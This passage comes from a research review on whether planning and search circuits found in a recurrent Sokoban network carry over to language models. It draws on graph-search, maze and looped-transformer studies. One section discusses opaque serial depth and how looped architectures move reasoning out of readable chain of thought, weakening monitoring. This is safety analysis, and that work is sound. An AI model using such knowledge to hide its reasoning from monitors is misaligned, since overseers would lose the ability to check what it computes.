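- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

Trott treats the first as the minimum and the others as additional evidence. Induction heads do fairly well on the first four, and Trott knows of no study that has checked the fifth.

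Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads depend on these heads. The study used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that started from different random weights. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how strongly each head attended to the preceding token in a set of English stories.

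Strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, at all four sizes. The curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads attended to the previous token more. The heads' layer was less consistent than their timing. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, which differed only in their random starting point, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

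These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured where the heads attend rather than their function, and all the models were trained on the same data. Position varied even though this is close to the easiest possible test of extrapolation.

For search, the functional axis would matter most. A language model that extended partial plans and weakened the ones that failed would match the Sokoban network on this axis even if it used different layers. If the components that found obstacles also fed into those that held the plans, the two models would match on the relational axis as well.

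### Where small runs do predict large ones

Small models are most useful for predicting pretraining loss, as in DeepSeek's forecast for its 67-billion-parameter model. Such forecasts rely on scaling laws, equations fitted to the results of smaller runs. A common form for a model with p parameters and d tokens of training data is:

L(p, d) = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and dataset became. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

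Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that poor tuning of training settings, such as the learning rate, was the main reason models below about 100 million parameters had given unreliable scaling laws. Many researchers had concluded that the models were too small. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't fit a reliable law. With 256, they accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model from models of 4 to 34 million. Small models need more combinations because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. In experiments on search, too, a small network may fail to learn only because its settings were poor.

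Even loss becomes hard to predict far beyond the data. As an invented example, let s be a model's size relative to the smallest one tested, and compare two laws:

1.0 + 1.0 × s^(−0.3)

0.8 + 1.2 × s^(−0.235)

Two fits of the same scaling law can both give a loss of 2.00 at the smallest model size and 1.50 at ten times that size, but give 1.02 and 0.85 at a million times the smallest size. Lourie and colleagues found similar disagreement when they fitted one law to different samples of small runs, mainly because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

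Researchers also used small models to decide where a transformer should rescale its activations, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their experiments favoured rescaling before each attention or feed-forward step, which is now the usual choice. But when they allowed the two designs to have different irreducible losses, the fitted scaling laws predicted that the older design would perform better at larger sizes they hadn't tested. They chose the newer design partly because it was easier to tune and performed better near the sizes they had measured.

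Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. A model's internal algorithm is probably even harder to predict. Loss averages a huge number of predictions, which largely hides changes in individual abilities. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic, for example, would barely show on the loss curve. Two models can also reach the same loss by different computations. For example, the loss-based score for in-context learning stayed roughly constant across model sizes, while the heads responsible for learning from examples changed.

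### Why these cases can't give a success rate

The claims that held up best in large models were fairly modest: that a simple component exists, that it appears at a certain point in training, or that an average continues along a curve. Claims about which mechanism explains an ability held up less well, but their problems became clear only when researchers tested larger models directly and added suitable controls, such as untrained networks.

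An explanation can fail to generalise even within one network. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to match brackets, then simplified the information one attention layer used. With only four dimensions left, the simplified version made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but it often disagreed with the original on unfamiliar ones, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Someone who had studied the simplified version only on familiar patterns would have underestimated what the original network could do.

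The share of successes among these cases is a poor estimate of the probability that the Sokoban findings will carry over. If three out of five cases counted as successes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, even if the five were a random sample of toy findings.

These findings are not a random sample, since researchers considered them important enough to test in larger models and probably never tested many others. They also overlap, since previous-token heads are part of the induction mechanism and two of the studies used Pythia models. The number of successes would also vary with wording, because induction heads are a success or a partial failure depending on which claim one tests.

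Search may also be less likely to carry over than the findings that carried over best. Trott suggests that induction heads generalise well partly because their function is closely tied to predicting the next token. Comparing several possible plans helps with far fewer documents than copying earlier text, which helps with almost any. The larger models in these tests were also well short of the frontier. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, removed heads from models with at most 7 billion parameters.

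## Data and size: search in small transformers trained on graphs and mazes

Small transformers trained on graphs and mazes are closer to language models than the Sokoban network, because they have the same basic architecture as most language models and learn by predicting tokens. If these transformers search and a pretrained language model doesn't, the most likely reasons are differences in data and size.

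### A graph task that needs search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths in directed graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, joined by one-way edges. The network reads a shuffled list of edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and must output in a single forward pass the next vertex on a path from start to goal. Finding a proof in a very simple logic is the same problem. Suppose Alice is a mammal, mammals have fur, mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded things can shiver. To prove that Alice can shiver, the right first step is to infer that she is warm-blooded.

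The researchers measure difficulty by the lookahead L, the number of steps the network has to search. If P is the path to the goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths that leave the start, then:

L = min{|P|, max |Sᵢ|}

where |P| is the length of P in steps. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is only 2, because the network can rule out the wrong branches by finding where they end.

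The team trained a six-layer network on 883 million examples from each of three sources:

- **Random graphs.** The lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur.
- **Star graphs.** Several chains of equal length leave the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.
- **Balanced graphs.** Every lookahead up to 20 is equally common, and extra vertices and edges make shortcuts useless, such as judging a vertex by how many edges it has.

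The network trained on random graphs scored 99% on new random graphs, but on balanced graphs its accuracy fell from 93% at a lookahead of 4 to 26% at a lookahead of 5. The network trained on star graphs scored at least 92% at every lookahead on balanced graphs, but only 65% on random graphs. The one trained on balanced graphs scored at least 96% in every test. All three networks had the same architecture, size and number of training examples, so the difference between searching 20 steps ahead and failing at 5 came from the training data.

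Balanced graphs are an extreme case of what sceptics complain about, because the researchers designed them so that only search would work. The network trained on random graphs is therefore more informative for this dispute. Most of its training examples needed only one or two steps of search, yet it learned to search three or four steps, though not to depths that the data hardly ever required.

### How the network finds a path

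For each vertex, the network seems to store the set of vertices found so far to be reachable from it. In each layer, attention looks up a vertex at the boundary of this set and merges that vertex's own set into it. This happens for all vertices at once, so the sets can grow very quickly. Saparov and colleagues call this procedure path merging.

Take a path of eight vertices, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8. The first layer reads the edges, so the set for vertex 1 contains 1 and 2. The later layers merge sets as follows:

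| After layer | Set for vertex 1 | Set for vertex 3 | Set for vertex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 3 to 8 | 5 to 8 |

In layer 4, for example, the set for vertex 1 ends at vertex 5, so the network merges in the set for vertex 5, which already reaches vertex 8. Four layers are therefore enough for a path of seven edges, while a network that followed one edge per layer would need seven layers. The sets reach at most 2^(k−1) steps after k layers, or 32 steps after six. The network then only has to choose the neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal.

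To test this account, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights to find the ones that affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to find what information each one depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried every vertex on the correct path to the final output. This was true of 92–99% of examples at each lookahead in the network trained on balanced graphs, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network.

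This measure shows that the necessary information reached the output, but not that the network used it properly. At a lookahead of 5, path merging explained 88% of the examples for the network trained on random graphs, although that network answered only 26% of such problems correctly.

Trained networks also fall short of the ideal procedure. In the network trained on balanced graphs, about 70–85% of merges used the largest sets available. It had more layers than it needed for a lookahead of 20, so it could succeed in training without doubling the sets every time. This probably explains why accuracy fell in another network, which was trained only on lookaheads up to 12. It scored 96% at 14, 67% at 16 and about 50% from 17 onwards.

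Unlike the Sokoban network, path merging follows every branch at once and needs no pruning or competition between routes. It evaluates only whether a set contains the goal, and the set doesn't need to record the order of the steps. Path merging generates candidates and selects among them, but someone who thinks search must compare the value of complete plans could reasonably say it isn't search.

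### Earlier work on trees and mazes

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a related algorithm in a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters. The model read the edges of a 16-vertex tree and output the path from the root to a chosen leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the entire path right for 99.7% of new trees.

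This network works backward from the goal. The first layer stores each edge at the position of its lower vertex. Each later layer looks up the parent of the current vertex and moves up one level, so together these layers cover at most five edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other vertices at the same time, stores these partial paths at input positions it no longer needs, and joins them. If this isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that favours non-leaf children of the current vertex, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end.

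The researchers tested the partial paths by replacing them with ones from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. So the same small network contains an exact algorithm, a parallel extension of it and a heuristic. A model may use both search and heuristics, depending on how hard the problem is.

The task is easier than it looks because a vertex in these trees can have two children but only one parent, so tracing the path back from the goal involves no choices. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, relies on the same asymmetry to show that a network can find the path from the root by tracing it back from the goal and then reversing it. Much of what Brinkmann and colleagues found is therefore multi-step reasoning that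 doesn't involve choosing between candidates.

The maze project that tilmanr and colleagues proposed in 2023 also produced results, mostly about networks' internal maps of mazes. In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained one transformer with 9.6 million parameters to solve mazes and another with 1.2 million to follow corridors without forks. In the maze solver, linear probes could read the layout of the whole maze from the activations for a single token after two of its 12 layers. This map became more accurate during training as the network got better at solving mazes. The researchers found no such map in the corridor follower. Because the two networks differed in size as well as task, the task alone may not explain the difference, but the result fits the idea that a network builds a map only if its task requires one.

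Those probes couldn't show that the network used the map. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They used sparse autoencoders on two transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, to find a feature for each connection between neighbouring cells. When they switched on the feature for a connection that didn't exist, the networks often planned a path through it. Switching features off worked less well. One network failed whenever the written maze had more connections than it had seen in training, but it could sometimes handle the same extra connections when the researchers added them directly to its activations.

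These mazes contain no loops, so each has only one solution. Neither study established how the networks get from the map to the path. The studies show that small transformers build an internal model of the problem, which planning may require, but they don't show that the networks compare routes.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

To test the effect of graph size, Saparov and colleagues kept the network at eight layers and trained 14 copies from different random starting points for each maximum graph size, up to about 50 vertices. The share of copies that had learned the task after 236 million examples fell towards zero as the graphs got larger. Some of these failures might have disappeared with longer training, since the successful network described above handled graphs of 41 vertices after training on nearly four times as many examples.

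Extra parameters didn't solve the problem. With graphs of up to 31 vertices, the team compared networks of 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. The larger ones improved faster at first but then stalled at the same level of error, and how long they stalled had no clear relation to size. A version with the one-directional attention that language models use gave similar results. The team concluded that more scale alone won't lead to robust search, although they accept that robust search might emerge in much larger models. Their largest network is about half the size of the smallest GPT-2, so their conclusion about scale is a long extrapolation.

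Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, extended the comparison to much larger models. They used star graphs, trained each model on a single depth, and told it only the correct first step. They counted a model as able to plan to a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so these figures are generous:

| Model | Parameters | Greatest depth |
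|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 1.6 million | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 32 billion | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Undisclosed | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | Undisclosed | 7 steps |

Increasing the parameters 20,000-fold and pretraining on text added two steps. Size helped much more with additional branches than with additional steps. The small transformer failed at three steps with ten branches, which the 7-billion-parameter model solved perfectly.

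Why did a tiny network manage 20 steps for Saparov and colleagues when GPT-4o couldn't learn six? Xu and colleagues point to the mixture of depths in the earlier training data, which let the network learn short searches first and extend them. As an invented example, suppose there are always two branches, all depths from 1 to 20 are equally common, and a network that can search d steps guesses on anything deeper. Its accuracy is:

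0.5 + d/40

Each additional step of search raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so training can build up the ability gradually. But if every example has a depth of 20, accuracy stays at 50% until the model can search all 20 steps, so improving from five steps to six does not raise it.

Their results with the larger models support this explanation. Models fine-tuned directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But some models trained on shallower problems did better than guessing at up to eight steps, so they could carry out a deeper search than models could discover through direct training. The comparison with Saparov and colleagues is less straightforward, because their network was trained on a constant supply of new graphs and could attend in both directions. When the small transformer in the newer study failed, it memorised its training graphs.

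### The same tasks for small and pretrained models

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested small transformers and pretrained language models on the same tasks. The small transformers had four layers and trained on one task at a time, with at most 65,536 different examples. The five pretrained models, all older than GPT-6 Astra, included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They were given a description of the task and three solved examples, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

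The researchers called a task easy for a kind of model if at least one model of that kind scored 90% or more on the largest inputs, after adjusting for guessing. These inputs had 256 elements for the small transformers and 128 for the pretrained models.

| Question | Small transformers | Pretrained models, no written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | Easy | Easy |
| Are at least half the bits 1? | Easy | Hard |
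| Which symbol is at this position? | Easy | Hard |
| What came after the previous occurrence of the last symbol? | Easy | Hard |
| Is this edge in the list? | Hard | Easy |
| Is there a path between these two vertices? | Hard | Hard |

The fourth question requires exactly what an induction head does. Language models have induction heads but still failed at it on long inputs, so finding a mechanism in a model doesn't guarantee that the model can apply it reliably to an unfamiliar task.

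The small transformers failed at the path question even on graphs with eight vertices. Saparov and colleagues may have got a different result because their network trained on over 13,000 times as many examples, and on graphs designed to teach search. The small transformers also couldn't learn to answer the question about a single edge when trained on the final answer alone. But when the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every edge as a match or not, the same architecture learned the task at almost every size. Such failures can therefore be misleading, because the network had the capacity to do the lookup but didn't learn it from the original training.

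Altabaa and colleagues attribute the differences between the two kinds of model to a mix of tokenization, training data, training methods and learning many tasks at once. Their experiment can't separate these from size. It also compares small transformers trained on thousands of examples with pretrained models given three examples in a prompt. A small transformer can devote all its weights to counting bits, for instance, whereas a pretrained model has to infer from the prompt which of its abilities to use. Poor performance on a small puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a pretrained model couldn't learn it.

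### Letting the models write

Writing out intermediate steps helps large models much more than small ones. Saparov and colleagues tested two formats for these steps. In one, the network carried out a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then backs up to the last unexplored turning. In the other, it repeatedly picked a vertex it had already visited and then one of that vertex's unvisited neighbours. Networks with only three or four layers could learn these tasks, since each step needs little computation. But they struggled more as the graphs grew, and extra parameters didn't reduce the amount of training needed.

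Xu and colleagues had far more success training models to write out the path backward from the goal. These models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. This is an easier kind of written search, because a star graph offers only one way back from the goal, whereas a depth-first search has to keep track of unexplored branches. The researchers also taught the models the procedure instead of leaving them to find it.

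Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 no such help. With reasoning switched on, it solved most of their tasks at every size up to 128, and the path questions aren't among the exceptions they list. Their graphs were random, so many of the paths may have been short. But a pretrained model that can write out its reasoning handles graphs several times larger than those the small networks failed on. This is evidence against treating the small-network results as a limit on what language models can do.

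### Which conclusions survive the change

The claim that transformers can learn to search within a forward pass holds under modest changes of data. Saparov and colleagues replaced the lists of edges with program-generated sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and small networks learned in much the same way. The claim also holds for larger models, but only for searches of a few steps. None of these studies has shown that ordinary text teaches a model to search, because the larger models were fine-tuned on graphs, were given solved examples in the prompt, or may have seen similar puzzles in pretraining.

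The evidence that training on mixed search depths matters is strong only for small models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each large model on one depth at a time, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o would get past five steps if its training data included every depth from one to 20. If it did, the low figures for pretrained models would reflect their training data more than their computational limits. A fixed number of layers does limit how far a model can search in a single pass, but path merging needs so few layers that five steps is unlikely to be close to that limit.

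The finding that extra parameters add little search depth holds up fairly well from networks of about a million parameters to GPT-5.4. It is less certain for the largest models because they also differ from the smaller ones in data and training.

The algorithms are known only in small networks. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms, and nobody has looked for path merging in one. The best hint comes from the mistakes of a Qwen2.5-7B model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned. On problems deeper than those in its training, 95% of its errors were cases where it named a vertex on the correct branch, but not the first one. A model that worked back from the goal and ran out of steps would make this error, while a model that guessed would usually choose a vertex on the wrong branch. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen models made such errors less often,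 which might mean that they combine several strategies.

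## Architecture: recurrent networks, fixed-depth transformers and looped language models

The transformers trained on graphs had to finish each search within a handful of layers. The Sokoban network, by contrast, runs nine layers per move, so by the end of the tenth move it has run 90 layers in sequence on the same level. It uses the same weights on every tick, so the kernel that extends a path by one square on the first tick can do so again on the thirtieth.

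This difference is the basis of an argument against applying the Sokoban findings to language models. A recurrent network can learn one step of a search and repeat it for as long as the problem requires. A standard transformer needs a separate copy of the step in every layer that uses it, and a hard enough problem would still require more layers than the model has. If this is right, the Sokoban network searches because it is recurrent, and a standard language model can't do the same within a forward pass.

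The argument combines a claim about what a transformer can compute with a claim about what it will learn in training, and the two claims need different evidence. It also assumes that frontier models have a fixed stack of layers that each run once, an assumption that became doubtful in 2026.

### What fixed depth rules out

Theorists usually study this limit by fixing the number of layers and letting the problem grow. Under standard but unproved conjectures, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can determine whether a path joins two vertices for graphs of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers can do this if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, as Sesodia, Sock and colleagues explain in *Inside the Loop* (2026).

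Path merging, the algorithm found in small transformers trained on graphs, can double its reach with each layer, so the number of layers it needs grows only logarithmically with path length. Eleven layers are enough for a path of 1,000 steps, and 21 for a path of a million. Depth still limits how long a path the model can find, but 48 layers would be enough for any graph it is likely to be given, provided that it had learned to double its reach with every layer and that its activations could hold all the intermediate results.

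Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. For example, working out what a computer program does generally requires knowing the result of each step before starting the next. Sokoban is partly like this, since each push changes the board for the next.

Written reasoning and looping both add serial steps. Each written token adds another full pass through the model, while a loop adds further runs of the same layers before the model writes anything. Sesodia and colleagues cite a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that each loop can simulate one step of a chain of thought. A loop can also pass on far more information than a single token holds, but people can't read that information.

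These proofs concern what some setting of the weights could compute. They don't show that training would find that setting, and many of the small transformers trained on larger graphs never learned a search that they had enough layers to perform.

### Counting the serial steps

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to count. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer it is roughly:

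layers × (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here w is the model's width (how many numbers it stores for each token), n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many pairs of numbers at the same time, then add the results in pairs, and so on, so adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 sequential steps.

In a hypothetical model with a width of 4,096 that reads up to 65,536 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 16 + 17 = 81 steps.

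| Model | Layer runs per token | Opaque serial depth | Layer runs in sequence over 1,000 written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, no loop | 24 | 1,944 | 24,000 |
| 24 layers, 12 of them run three times | 48 | 3,888 | 48,000 |
| 48 layers, no loop | 48 | 3,888 | 48,000 |

Looping half the layers three times doubles the hidden depth, as doubling the number of layers would. Writing 1,000 tokens multiplies the total depth by 1,000 but leaves the hidden depth unchanged, because every pass ends in a token that people can read.

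The Sokoban network fits none of these rows. It produces no text between moves, so its hidden depth keeps growing for as long as it plays. Its closest counterpart would be a language model that passed its activations, instead of a token, from each reasoning step to the next. Redwood Research calculates the depth of such a model by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of steps. It expects even fairly small models of this kind to be far deeper than any current open model that reasons in text, none of which exceeds a depth of 17,000.

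### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that part of GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping.

OpenAI has confirmed less than this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on social media that the depth of the computation graph for its current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in full in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*). He called the reporting confused but didn't deny that Astra uses recurrent depth (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*). Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would amount to an admission, but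 it is a journalist's paraphrase. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture. Five days after the report, his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) discussed why written reasoning was becoming harder to rely on for monitoring but didn't mention recurrent depth.

We can infer little about looping from the bound on depth. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it was 100, Astra could run up to 200 layers per token. Those could be 200 separate layers or 50 layers run four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that there are three or four loops, reasoning that a looped model is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4 before looping. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who notes that the statement would still be true if the number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now.

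Whatever its architecture, Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are for people with a calculator, pencil and paper. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes and reports clear gains on puzzles and other tasks that require serial reasoning. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set.

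The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a narrower test where models had to track variables through a long list of simple calculations and give only the final value. Astra managed about seven times as many steps as GPT-4, and four times as many as the next best OpenAI model. It did this partly by using statistical tricks to guess the result without doing every step. In versions designed to defeat such tricks, it still managed about three times as many steps as any other model.

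If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference. Astra may use its layers better, which would fit Pachocki's account that improved pretraining is making models smarter without written reasoning. The post's author suspects that the stated depth leaves something out. Either way, the calculations involve no choice between alternatives, so the test measures serial computation, not search.

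### GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini

Two developers have been more open. On November 23, 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that runs 28 of its layers twice per token, according to Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026). In an earlier comparison at 30 billion parameters, Zhipu found that looping markedly improved mathematical and scientific reasoning with about 10% more training computation. The chains of thought also became shorter, which suggests that some of the reasoning had moved from the text into the forward pass. Zhipu plans to increase both model size and loop depth.

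Three days earlier, the American company Thinking Machines had released Inkling 2 Mini, a much smaller model whose weights anyone can download. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of its 24 layers run three times per token and the other 12 run once, for a total of 48 layer runs. The model has 26.4 billion parameters but uses only 3.4 billion for any one token.

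A comparison between Inkling 2 Mini and some other model couldn't isolate the effect of looping, since the two would differ in many other ways. Thinking Machines therefore also released a research model with a variable number of loops, so that researchers can change the number of passes and keep the weights the same. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives these results:

- The time horizon without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three.
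- Scores on a test of serial reasoning kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as the model had in training.
- More passes improved results on GraphWalks BFS, in which the model has to explore a graph outward from a given vertex, and on MRCR v2, which involves finding the right passage in a long conversation.
- More passes didn't improve results on tests of factual knowledge.
- The chain of thought grew shorter with more passes but stayed legible.

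This is some of the best evidence that looping helps a language model in a specific way. Running the same weights more times lets the model carry a computation further, though it doesn't let the weights store more facts. The gains beyond the training range also resemble the Sokoban network's gains from extra thinking time.

The effect is modest, though, as three passes multiplied the time horizon by only 2.3. If the two tests are comparable, Astra's estimated horizon is 24 to 65 times longer than the looped model's 37 seconds, so most of the difference must come from something other than a few extra passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that a model's horizon doubles when its number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. By that estimate, the gain from three passes equals the gain from adding about 37% more layers. If the loop covers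 more than a fifth of the research model's layers, repeating a layer lengthens the horizon less than adding a new one. This is only a rough guide, because the models compared in the estimate also differed in other ways.

Looping hasn't made written reasoning unnecessary either. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 38% more tokens per task than Qwen3.8 27B, an unlooped model with the same overall score, although Inkling needed much less computation in total. A looped model can still do most of its searching in text, so we can't tell from a better GraphWalks score alone whether the model explored the graph in its activations or in its chain of thought.

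### Fixed points and repeated stages

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four open models with up to 3.5 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics problems. They asked whether a model's activations settle as its loop keeps running.

A process has settled when another pass changes nothing. If S is one pass through the looped layers and X the activations, the model has then reached a fixed point:

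S(X) = X

For example, if each pass halves a number and adds 1, starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. A pass applied to 2 gives 2 again.

Three of the four models quickly approached such a point. Their activations still change from one layer to the next within a pass, but each layer does almost the same thing on every pass, so the model repeats the same cycle. Ouro's activations kept drifting even after many passes. The difference seems to depend partly on whether the model receives the prompt again on every pass, as all but Ouro do. The Sokoban network also receives the picture of the board again at every tick.

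Blayney and colleagues also found that in several looped models, each pass tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary transformer, in which early layers combine information from different tokens and late layers refine the prediction of the next one. Huginn, the largest of the four, didn't follow the pattern of any known unlooped model.

This looks more like repeated processing than like a search that extends a plan by one step per pass. But it doesn't rule out search, because a search that had found its answer would also stop changing. The stages are also too coarse to settle the question. A layer that combines information from different tokens might be comparing two plans or working out what a pronoun refers to, and the two would look much the same on this measure.

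### When the model settles on a token

If passes were steps of a search, the model's top answer would often change from one pass to the next, and harder problems would need more passes. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues tested this in eight models by reading out the most likely next token after every pass (*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, 2026).

In six of the models, 76–89% of the generated tokens were final after the first pass, and later passes mostly made the model more confident. In another model, 96% were final by the second pass. Only Huginn needed many passes, with 33% of tokens final after the first and 90% only after 8 to 11 of 16.

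The number of times the preferred token changed barely depended on difficulty. It differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. Huginn was again an exception, but only in arithmetic, where the count rose from 1.3 with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers.

More passes could also reduce accuracy. The smaller Ouro model, trained with four passes, predicted the next token of its prompts correctly 60.5% of the time at its best and 58% after six passes. Two Ouro models with further training in reasoning mostly did best after one or two passes. By contrast, the research model from Thinking Machines kept improving on serial reasoning well beyond its training range, though the two tests measured different things.

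These results are evidence against looped models searching on every token, but there was little reason to expect that they would, since most tokens in a solution follow easily from the ones before. Search would help at the few points where the model chooses an approach, and an average over all tokens would largely hide search at those points. A harder problem may also lead the model to write more steps without making each step harder. A model could also settle on its next token early and use the remaining passes to prepare for later tokens, which a readout of the next token wouldn't detect.

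### Following a chain through the loop

Sesodia and colleagues chose a task with known intermediate steps so they could see what each pass computes. The network reads the shuffled edges of a one-way cycle of 16 numbered nodes, then a starting node and a number of hops. In one example, four hops from node 3 lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9, so the correct answer is 9.

They trained looped transformers and ordinary ones with the same number of layer runs. One of the looped networks had four layers that ran eight times, giving 32 layer runs with 3.2 million parameters. The ordinary network had 32 separate layers and 25.7 million parameters. The results depended heavily on the learning rate:

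| Learning rate | Looped networks that solved the task | Ordinary networks that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The middle row shows that the task doesn't require a loop, although the results at the highest rate alone could easily have suggested that it does. The looped network learned over a wider range of settings and needed fewer training steps on average, so its advantage is that training finds a solution more easily. On cycles of 32 nodes, where the chains are longer, both kinds of network mostly failed, though one of the three looped networks learned to follow six hops.

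The two kinds of network also reached the answer differently. In the looped network, linear probes could read each successive node a few layers after the previous one. In the ordinary networks that solved the task, the probes could read only the starting node for the first 25 layers. In the four-hop example, all three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30. To check that the looped network used the intermediate nodes, the researchers replaced its state partway through with one from a run that had started at a different node. They concluded that its answer causally depended on these intermediate states.

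A looped transformer resembles the Sokoban network most clearly in that both reuse the same weights to extend a path and keep the partial result in a form that a simple probe can read. This resemblance suggests that the methods developed for Sokoban might work better on looped language models than on ordinary ones, where the same intermediate results may be harder to find.

The staircase may not appear in every looped network, however. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, examined a looped network with 30 million parameters that answers questions by chaining invented facts. The answer typically appeared on the first pass for one-fact questions and on the fourth for chains of ten. But the intermediate facts never appeared when Lam-Muir read the activations through the network's own output stage. That method only detects what the network is close to outputting,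 so a trained probe might have found them.

### Search or deeper processing

Following a chain in Sesodia and colleagues' cycles isn't search, because every node has exactly one successor, so the network has no alternative successors to generate or compare. The cycle does offer a less obvious choice of direction, since 15 hops forward lead to the same node as one hop backward. The researchers checked one of their looped networks and found that it went forward even where the backward route was shorter, so it had learned to carry out a procedure and wasn't looking for the better route.

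The results from Inkling's research model are open to a similar objection. Extra passes helped it explore graphs, which is close to search, but they also helped it find passages in long conversations, which isn't. The simplest explanation is that extra passes make the network deeper, and many tasks benefit from depth.

The same objection doesn't hold for the Sokoban network, because its path channels showed two routes competing during the extra ticks. Measurements of looped language models show that activations settle, stages repeat and predictions sometimes change, but they don't show that a model held two plans and dropped the worse one. Looping makes search more plausible by removing an obstacle to it, but it isn't evidence that search takes place.

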